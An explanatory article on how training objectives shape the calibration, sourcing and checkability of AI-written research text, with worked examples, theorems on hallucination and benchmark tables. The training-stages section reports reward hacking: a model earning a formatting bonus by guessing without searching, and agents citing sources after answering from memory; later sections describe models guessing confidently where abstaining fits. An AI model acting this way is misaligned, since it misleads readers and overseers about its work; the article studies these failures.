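# Calibration, Sourcing and Checkability of AI-Written Research Text, and How Training Objectives Affect Them

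## What calibration, sourcing and checkability mean, and how models are trained

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting one word after another. People now use them to write literature reviews, policy briefs and background reports, which make factual claims that most readers cannot judge from their own knowledge. Long-standing conventions of research writing address this problem by requiring authors to claim no more than their evidence supports, name their sources, and present their work so that others can check it. Developers train these models on other targets, such as predicting the next word of a text or producing answers that a judge rates highly, and it is not obvious how far those targets lead to text that follows the conventions.

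This invented sentence could appear in an AI-written literature review: "Halvorsen and Reyes (2021) found that text-message reminders cut missed hospital appointments by 38%." Calibration is whether the sentence is as certain as the evidence allows. The unqualified "found" would be too certain if it rested on one small trial. Sourcing is whether the paper exists and gives that figure. Checkability is how long a reader would need to verify both. A sentence can do well on one measure and badly on another. The figure might be right even if the paper doesn't exist, and a real paper might contain the figure even though ten later trials found a much smaller effect.

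### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence are true. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that calibration is a property of a population of claims. The reminder sentence alone therefore cannot be called calibrated. Measuring calibration requires a confidence level for each claim and a judgment of whether the claim is right. Exam answers are easy to judge, but long reports are harder because a paragraph can be partly right and researchers have no settled way of deciding what counts as one claim.

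Suppose a model states 100 claims at 90% confidence and 70 of them are true. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts claims into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = sum over groups of (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here there is one group, and the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. The Brier score is the average of (stated probability − outcome)² over all claims, where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Each of the 70 true claims adds 0.01 and each of the 30 false ones adds 0.81, for a total of 25, which divided by 100 claims gives a score of 0.25. Lower is better on both measures. A model that assigned 50% to every claim would also have a Brier score of 0.25, so the confident model does no better on that measure.

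Two other models could make the same 100 claims with different confidence:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all 100 claims (70 true) | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 70% for all 100 claims (70 true) | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% for 60 claims (54 true), 40% for the other 40 (16 true) | 0 | 0.15 |

The model that always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the reader identify which 30 claims to distrust. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same case to separate calibration from discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. ECE measures only calibration. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) notes that the Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. It is also a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is best when a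 model reports its true probability.

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). These probabilities are one kind of confidence, and the confidence expressed in the model's text is another. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) defines a score of each kind for the same answer. The token score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens, and the verbalized score is the probability the model writes in its text. The two kinds of confidence don't have to match, so a model could assign a probability of 0.4 to "38%" and still write the reminder sentence without a qualification.

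Token probabilities don't always directly measure a model's confidence in an answer. In a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single letter, so that letter's probability can be used as the model's confidence. But a model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris" or "It's Paris", and the probability of either wording understates its confidence in the city. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by sampling many answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and taking the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Readers of a report don't see any of these figures. They see a number, a hedge (a word such as "probably" that weakens a claim), an abstention such as "I don't know", or a flat assertion. Evidence that a model's probabilities are calibrated therefore doesn't show whether the confidence expressed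 in its prose is calibrated.

### Four properties of a citation

A citation has four properties to check: the source exists, it is on the topic, it supports the claim, and the claim came from it. The citation to Halvorsen and Reyes could fail on any of these. The paper may not exist, which would make the citation a fabricated reference. It may exist but deal with something else, such as the cost of hospital software. It may deal with missed appointments but report a drop of 18%, or report 38% for a single clinic. Or it may match the sentence exactly, although the model never drew the figure from it.

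Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, built separate tests for existence, topic and support in reports that cite web pages. A program checks whether the link returns a readable page. A language model then compares the page with the sentence that cites it, once for the topic and once for the specific facts, numbers and dates. A claim fails the support test if the page contradicts it, does not contain it, or leaves the matter uncertain. The link test only approximates existence, since a real article behind a paywall fails it. A claim can also pass the support test and still be false, because the cited page may contain the same error.

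It is harder to establish whether the claim came from the source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the cited document was given to the model, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" from what it learned in training and then look for a document to cite. If it picks a page that names Berlin as the capital, the citation looks the same as a faithful one, even though the page had no effect on the answer. It might also pick a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there, in which case the citation doesn't support the answer either. Some systems are designed to write the answer first and search for support afterward.

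If a source supports a claim, how the claim was produced matters little to a reader who opens the source. But most readers will not open it, and they take the citation as a sign that the claim came from reading. Searching for a passage that agrees with a ready-made answer is also a poor way to find passages that disagree with it.

### The cost of checking

Checking a research text involves finding its central claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering unstated assumptions, testing whether the evidence supports the claims, judging the methods, and keeping track of limitations (Ma, 2026, *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*). An author organises an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. Adding a page number to the "Halvorsen and Reyes" citation might cut the check from half an hour to a few minutes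 without changing the wording of the claim.

Few readers check every claim, so it also matters how much a partial check reveals. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models a reader who can check only a fixed number of claims, and calculates the probability that a text is reliable given that it passed. Suppose a reader thinks a text is equally likely to be sound or to contain two false claims. The reader checks five claims at random, would recognise a false one, and finds none. If the text has 20 claims, a version with two false ones would pass about 55% of the time, so the reader's confidence that the text is sound should rise from 50% to 64%. If it has 100 claims, a version with two false ones would pass about 90% of the time, so confidence should rise only to 53%. The longer text has a lower error rate, so a reader who needs only most of the claims to be true is no worse off, but one who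 needs all of them to be true learns very little from the five checks.

### What each stage of training rewards

Developers train a model in stages, each of which adjusts the same parameters towards a different target. Two papers describe these stages in enough detail to show what the targets are. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) covers a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) covers a training recipe from Amazon.

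**Pretraining** comes first. The model processes a very large body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, and at each position assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as maximising the sum of log P(next token | all tokens before it). A probability of 0.5 on the token that actually follows adds −0.69 to the sum, and a probability of 0.01 adds −4.6, so the objective heavily penalises very low probabilities on the actual next token. Where the text has a citation, the model scores higher for assigning more probability to those authors and that year, whether or not the cited work supports the sentence. The objective therefore favours true statements only to the extent that the training text is true.

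**Imitation of example answers**, which developers call supervised fine-tuning, turns the pretrained model into one that responds to requests. The model is again trained to predict the next word, but on demonstrations of good answers. Chang and colleagues used about nine million examples, many containing text written by other models. They included questions and search results as context but scored the model only on the assistant's side of each exchange. Training rewards resemblance to the example, whether or not the model has the information the example's author had. If an example states a figure without hedging, the model is trained to do the same, even if it has no grounds for the figure.

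**Preference training** uses comparisons between answers instead of example answers. People, or a model standing in for them, choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r such that the probability of choosing A over B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then makes the assistant more likely to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. Direct preference optimization needs less compute because it trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Preference training rewards whatever makes the judge prefer an answer, so it does not reward qualities the judge did not examine. For example, a person comparing two literature reviews may favour the one with more references without opening any of them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward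 Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this scoring as compression, because a single number has to represent truthfulness, tone, safety and much else.

In **reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)**, the model attempts a problem and a program marks the answer, so the mark doesn't depend on anyone's taste. In the reasoning stage of Rufus-Air, the reward is 1 or 0, and 83.5% of the problems ask for a final answer in a marked box, which the program compares with a short reference answer. The reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, the sources or the soundness of the reasoning. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a derivation, as does "certainly 42" compared with "probably 42".

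The order of the later training stages varies. Olmo 3's reasoning model went through imitation, then preference training, then RLVR. Chang and colleagues put preference training last because they considered a learned reward the easiest to game and wanted to optimize against it for the shortest time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, reports that developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work. We therefore can't tell from a finished assistant's overconfident tone which stage caused it.

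### Retrieval, research agents and automated judges

Without retrieval, a model has to cite from memory, using only its parameters. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes the usual retrieval setup, in which the system fetches passages that match the question and the model writes an answer with those passages in view, marking each sentence with the passage it supposedly came from. If the markers point only to fetched passages, the cited sources almost certainly exist, but a source may still be off topic, fail to support the sentence, or not be where the model got the claim.

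A deep research agent searches the web in many steps and writes a report with citations. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces its choices to three: run a search, fetch a page, or stop and write from the evidence collected so far. Simple retrieval passes evidence straight into an answer. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes an agent that also plans, analyses and keeps intermediate notes, and a claim can become separated from its source at any of these steps. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* promised documented output with clear citations that would be easy to verify. OpenAI trained its agent with reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, according to its *Deep Research System Card* (2025). Some tasks had known answers and others were open-ended with a grading rubric, and a language model did the grading.

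Such a grader, or automated judge, is a language model that scores another model's text using instructions or a reference answer. Developers use judges to supply rewards during training, and researchers use them to measure the results. A weakness in judges can therefore affect both the text that models learn to write and how that text is measured.

In the search stage of Rufus-Air, a judge compares the agent's final answer with the correct one and gives a score between 0 and 1. The agent can earn a positive reward only if at least two of its tool calls succeeded, but the answer doesn't have to depend on what those calls returned. An agent could search twice, ignore the results and still earn full reward by answering from memory. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this and look for such cases in the agent's logs, since the reward cannot detect them. An earlier version of the reward also included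 a small bonus for putting an answer in the required box, but they removed the bonus after the model learned to earn it by guessing without searching.

The bonus is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured reward while doing worse at the goal it was meant to represent. Wang and colleagues trace reward hacking to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The definition requires actual harm to the intended goal, so a reward that merely leaves something out has not been hacked, though the omission may make hacking possible.

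### Conflict, indifference or partial service

Training can leave out a research norm without working against it, so these many omissions do not show that training conflicts with the norms of research. Training conflicts with a norm when it rewards breaking the norm more than following it. For example, if a marking scheme gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. The search reward in Rufus-Air seems to leave a norm out rather than work against it, since an honest citation and one added after the fact receive the same reward.

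Training objectives may also partly serve the norms. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining can improve calibration. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to each answer in a set, but only 60% of them are right. Lowering those probabilities would improve its next-word predictions, so pretraining should reduce the error, provided the model can tell how confident it is before it starts to write. Similarly, rewarding an agent for answering questions it cannot answer from memory encourages it to find pages that contain the answers. The same objective can also affect different norms differently, for example by improving the calibration of word probabilities without changing citations. The most direct evidence comes from comparing a model before and after a given training stage. The relevant property should get worse if the objective conflicts with the norm, stay roughly the same if the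 objective is indifferent to it, and improve if the objective partly serves it.

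## Next-word prediction, right-or-wrong scoring and confident guesses

Next-word prediction and right-or-wrong marking are simple enough that researchers can prove what each rewards. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use such proofs to explain hallucinations, by which they mean plausible falsehoods that a model states confidently. They argue that pretraining produces hallucinations even when the training text contains no errors, and that most benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) then reward guessing. The paper appeared in *Nature* and builds on their 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

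In one of their examples, they asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. Each gave a different wrong answer, and none said "I don't know" or asked for more context. An invented reference in a literature review is a similar error, since it is written like a real one and readers can't tell from the wording that it is false.

### Why generating true text is harder than recognising it

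The first half of the argument compares writing with a yes-or-no test, in which a model must sort plausible texts on some subject into valid texts and errors. An error is any text that contains at least one falsehood, and "I don't know" counts as valid. Half of the test items are valid texts drawn from the same source as the training data, and the other half are errors picked at random. The model needs no extra training for the test because it already assigns a probability to every text. A text is classified as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors.

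Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when writing is tied to its error rate on this test:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and errors. Their ratio is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
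- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's own output that lies above the cutoff and the share of the training distribution made up of those same texts.

The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. Errors fill half of it, so each error has a weight of 1/(2|E|). If the model wrongly accepts an error, it must generate that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice that weight. Now suppose the model wrongly rejects valid texts that make up 30% of the training distribution, and therefore 15% of the test. If δ is close to zero, about 30% of the model's own output also lies below the cutoff. Very little of that output can be valid texts, because there are few of them and each has a tiny probability. Errors must therefore make up nearly all of the 30%, which is twice the 15% of the test that the model wrongly rejected.

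The bound can be tight, as the example of a single birthday shows. Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes err_iiv one half. No date lies above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

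### Facts that appear once in the training text

If a birthday never appears in the training text, a model cannot infer it from patterns in other people's birthdays. It can do no better than a coin flip at telling the true date from a random false one. The proof, in the paper's supplement, treats the true date as if it were chosen at random after training, since the model cannot depend on a date it never saw. Misclassifying half of the unseen birthdays implies, after doubling, that nearly all the model's answers about them are wrong.

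The overall error rate is therefore at least about the share of answers that the training text leaves out. That share can't be counted directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it from the facts that appear exactly once. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions.

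The full theorem has correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays with s = 0.20 and N = 100 million, the guaranteed error rate is about 18%, minus δ. With one million examples it falls to about 8%, because the third term alone is 0.12. The rule is therefore a statement about very large bodies of text.

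Facts that appear only once in the training text matter because their number indicates how many other facts the text never mentions. A model's errors need not be about the once-seen facts, since it may well correctly reproduce a date from a single obituary.

Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that comes close to the lowest error rate the theorem allows. It memorises every answer in its training text. On questions that text doesn't answer, it says "I don't know" as often as that response appears in the training distribution and otherwise picks an answer at random.

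The theorem assumes that each question has one right answer, in effect drawn at random, and that there is only one way to write it. Real facts are less arbitrary. For example, a researcher's field narrows down the journals that might have published a paper, so an informed guess can beat a random one. The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that the questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates where either of these two assumptions fails, so the bound is probably too low.

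Kalai and colleagues doubt that the once-seen rule explains hallucinated references, which have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Researchers publicise their work, so a paper's title tends to appear on a personal web page, in a curriculum vitae, on a publication server and in other papers' reference lists. The share of titles seen only once should therefore be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest instead that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The once-seen rule may fit other details of a paper better. The page on which a result appears, or the effect in one subgroup of patients, may occur in a single document even when hundreds of documents cite the paper. A model could then give a real title and author but have no basis for the figure it attributes to them.

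The theory covers such weaknesses of the model as well as gaps in the text. If no setting of a model's parameters can separate valid texts from errors, the model must also generate errors. For example, older "trigram" models predicted each word from only the previous two. The last two words are "out of" in both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", so a trigram model makes the same predictions for both and must be wrong at least half the time when choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". More data wouldn't fix this, but a better model would. In a modern counterpart that Kalai and colleagues report in the preprint, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten separate trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and found one.

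### Calibrated word probabilities and honest answers

In 2024, Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the once-seen rule in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their theorem uses a special kind of calibration, so it doesn't contradict the usual view that calibration makes a model more trustworthy.

The quantity δ is the difference between how common texts above the cutoff are in a model's output and how common they are in the training distribution. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, as with calibration in general, correcting such a mismatch improves next-word predictions. A δ of zero is a weak requirement, since a model that gave every possible text the same probability would also meet it. A trained model that meets it imitates both how human writers phrase dates and how often they state them. Even for a person whose birthday it never learned, it writes a birthday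 about as often as they would.

A model that always answers "I don't know" never gives the date, whereas the training distribution always does, so δ is 1, its maximum. The bound then allows an error rate of zero, which the model achieves. The model is badly miscalibrated relative to its training text, but it makes no unsupported claims. Calibration of stated confidence is a separate matter, because it concerns how often claims are true. A model that said it was 1/365 certain of a particular date would be calibrated in this sense, although Kalai and colleagues remark that nobody talks like that.

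False statements are therefore unavoidable only for a model that keeps imitating its training text. The preprint's counterexample is a program that answers questions using a fixed database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Later training can likewise make a language model abstain more, which increases δ. But δ can also increase because the model becomes more confident in its guesses, so a larger δ does not guarantee honesty. The preprint reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model's answer probabilities were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

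### An experimental test of the once-seen rule

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the rule on models whose training data they controlled. They first used bigram models, which predict each item only from the previous one. Each model learned from 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often records repeated, had each model generate 10,000 new records, and counted the false ones. As the share of records that appeared only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly in a straight line from 0% to about 50%.

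The direction agrees with the theorem, but the once-seen share was about twice the error rate, so it would have been a poor forecast. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the once-seen share. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied a good deal with the type of model and data, and treated the theorem as a guide to the direction of effects. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it.

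A second experiment used invented biographies and four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families. Models again made fewer false statements when fewer biographies appeared only once. Miao and Kearns then deliberately increased miscalibration by repeating some training examples. When they repeated 5% of the smallest T5 model's examples ten times near the end of training, its false statements fell by about 40%. The model had become overconfident about the repeated facts, so it wrote about them more often and wrote less often about facts it had learned poorly.

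This supports the theorem's trade-off between calibration and error, but repetition is a doubtful remedy for research text. The model avoided errors by changing the subject and didn't learn to mark uncertain claims. Its accuracy on specific factual questions also stopped improving, while a model trained without the repetition continued to improve. In the GPT-2 models, which are built more like current chatbots, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. Nobody has shown that these figures hold for models trained on trillions of words, where facts that appear only once are much harder to count.

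### Why guessing beats abstaining

The second half of the argument concerns what happens after pretraining. Under right-or-wrong scoring, any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than an abstention, even a random guess at someone's birthday, which is right about once in 365 attempts.

A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a model has a probability q of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention earns 0, the expected score of answering is

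q − (1 − q)L

which is greater than zero only when q is greater than L/(1 + L). Kalai and colleagues call this threshold t. A penalty of 1 point makes it worthwhile to answer above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The preprint pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for an abstention and nothing for an error.

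Human exams have long used penalties for wrong answers, but the best-known tests of language models rarely do. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which asks models to repair software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

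Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but that does not replace a penalty for wrong answers. A model that gave only wrong answers, with 0% confidence in each, would have a calibration error of zero, but a reader who ignored the confidence figures would still get only false information.

OpenAI's blog post about the preprint, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the results of two of its models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. With a penalty for errors, their average scores per question would be:

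| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.24 | −0.51 | −2.01 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.22 | −0.04 | −0.56 |

The older model leads only when wrong answers carry almost no penalty, and a penalty of 0.05 points is enough to put the newer model ahead. At a penalty of 1 point, both models score below zero, so a program that abstained on every question would beat them. The newer model was right on 46% of the questions it attempted, just under the 50% needed to break even at that penalty. Nobody had told either model about a penalty, so these scores don't show how well the models could have adapted to one.

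### What happens when the question states the scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to the question, which they call an open rubric. For example, the rule might be that a right answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 point, and the model should abstain if its answer is less than 50% likely to be right. When the rule is unstated, one model may abstain more than another simply because it answers as if the penalty for errors were larger. When the rule is stated, evaluators can test whether a model abstains more as the penalty increases.

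The first models tested this way were GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. With no scoring rule stated, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and abstained on 63.2%, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly. When the question included the rule that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell to 1.5%, its accuracy rose to 21.8%, and its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Under the same rule, o4-mini answered 20.2% correctly. If GPT-5-mini's other answers stayed about the same, only about one in eleven of its extra guesses was right, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have answered wrongly.

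The main experiment, run in February 2026, tested a simple way of reducing errors in four leading models of the time: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. (*Reproducing the experiments*, a guide to the accompanying code, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers to each question agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The method works because guesses tend to vary. For example, when the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. The method doesn't catch a mistake that the model makes both times.

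The table shows each model's average score without the consistency check and then with it:

| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
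| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column gives scores with no penalty and no stated rule, which is how most leaderboards work. There, the check lowered every model's score, though it also removed many errors. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. The share of wrong answers is the difference between a model's scores at penalties of 0 and 1. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a method that removed about four errors for every right answer it lost.

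When the scoring rule was stated, the check improved every score, even with no penalty. But the no-penalty result depends partly on a change of method. Where the instructions made abstaining pointless, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers when the answers disagreed, instead of abstaining. The experiment therefore shows that developers can fit the method to the scoring when the rule is stated, not that one fixed method for reducing errors works best under every rule.

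Stating the rule changed the models' behaviour even without the check. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told that wrong answers carried no penalty, so it had been withholding some answers it could get right.

In nearly all cases, models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough at higher stakes. Without the consistency check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. At a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were right. This measures overconfidence directly, without requiring the model to state its confidence as a number. The preprint calls the skill it tests behavioural calibration.

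People who ask for a literature review rarely say how much an error would matter to them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that tests with no stated rule are closer to ordinary use. Their scoring also allows only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A research text can also give a range, leave out a doubtful detail or say that a finding rests on one small trial. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) criticises single-answer scoring more broadly, because it ignores how a model spreads its belief across the possible answers and abstention. Under such scoring, two models that give the same wrong date get the same mark, even if one was nearly certain and the other almost abstained.

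### How benchmarks affect what models learn

Benchmark scores do not adjust a model's parameters, so a benchmark cannot by itself teach a model to guess. OpenAI concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is that developers consult scores when they choose data, training methods and the model to release. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues support it with a survey of benchmarks and a demonstration of the incentive, and do not document cases in which a developer rejected a more reliable model because its accuracy was lower.

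Right-or-wrong benchmarks reward guessing, but they do not by themselves determine which models developers release. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it abstained on half of the SimpleQA questions and was slightly less accurate than o4-mini. The argument that right-or-wrong scoring encourages guessing is stronger for RLVR, where the score is the training reward, although developers can include a penalty for errors in that reward.

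Post-training also removes many errors that pretraining leaves behind. The preprint cites studies in which preference training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The training text repeats these errors often, so a human judge has a fair chance of recognising them. Judges are less likely to notice a wrong date in an obscure biography. Search helps with such facts, but when a search finds nothing, an agent that gets no credit for saying so still does better by guessing.

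### Error and abstention rates in 2026

Some developers now report a score that penalises errors. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes the company's main measure of factual accuracy as right answers minus wrong ones, a penalty of one point per error. On Anthropic's internal set of hard factual questions, without web search, the model answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong. Its net score was therefore about 33 out of 100. With a penalty of three points per error, it would have been about −21.

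OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, shows how easily such figures can be misread. The website Live in the Future reports that the model scored 57% accuracy and an 86% "hallucination rate" on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis. The second figure is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. This means that about 37% of all its responses were wrong, and it declined to answer only about 6% of the questions. The questions in this test and in Anthropic's are hard, so neither result estimates the error rate in an ordinary report.

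Newer models do not always abstain more. In June 2026, Anthropic described hallucination as markedly improved in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. On those results, a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank Mythos 5.1 above Mythos 5, while one that deducted three points for each error would rank it below. Anthropic has since announced a successor in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

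## Rewards for correct answers and rewards for honest confidence

Several research groups have measured how RLVR's right-or-wrong rewards affect a model's confidence. They have also tried rewards that depend on the stated confidence or give credit for abstaining.

### Confidence before and after RLVR

The best-known early evidence is a pair of histograms OpenAI published in 2023, which show that GPT-4's answer probabilities were less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. That training mainly rewarded answers that people preferred, so the histograms show that post-training can damage calibration, but they don't isolate the effect of rewarding correct answers.

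Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured that effect directly. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used RLVR algorithm. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, eight in this case, and a program marks them. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The researchers took confidence both from token probabilities and from a number the model wrote after its answer. These are the averages over five sets of mathematics problems:

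| Confidence measure | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities, after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated number, before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated number, after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Discrimination here is the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The overconfidence column resembles ECE but counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. Under the paper's formula it could never exceed ECE, but it often does, so the calculation must have used different weights. The direction of change is therefore safer to rely on than the size.

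ECE fell on both measures, but this does not necessarily contradict the idea that RLVR harms calibration, because accuracy rose by 11 points, which alone narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. The model's average token confidence on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose during training from about 0.88 to above 0.98, so it did not become more cautious. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right, and its stated confidence ended up almost useless for this. On three programming tests, ECE fell on two while overconfidence rose on all three.

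The harm to calibration is easier to see when accuracy doesn't rise. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. RLVR raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 39.7% to 63.0% and lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed (53.3% before, 53.9% after), but ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

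A model that states 100% confidence in every answer and is right 63% of the time would have an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and a discrimination of 0.50. Damani and colleagues report the same values for HotpotQA after RLVR.

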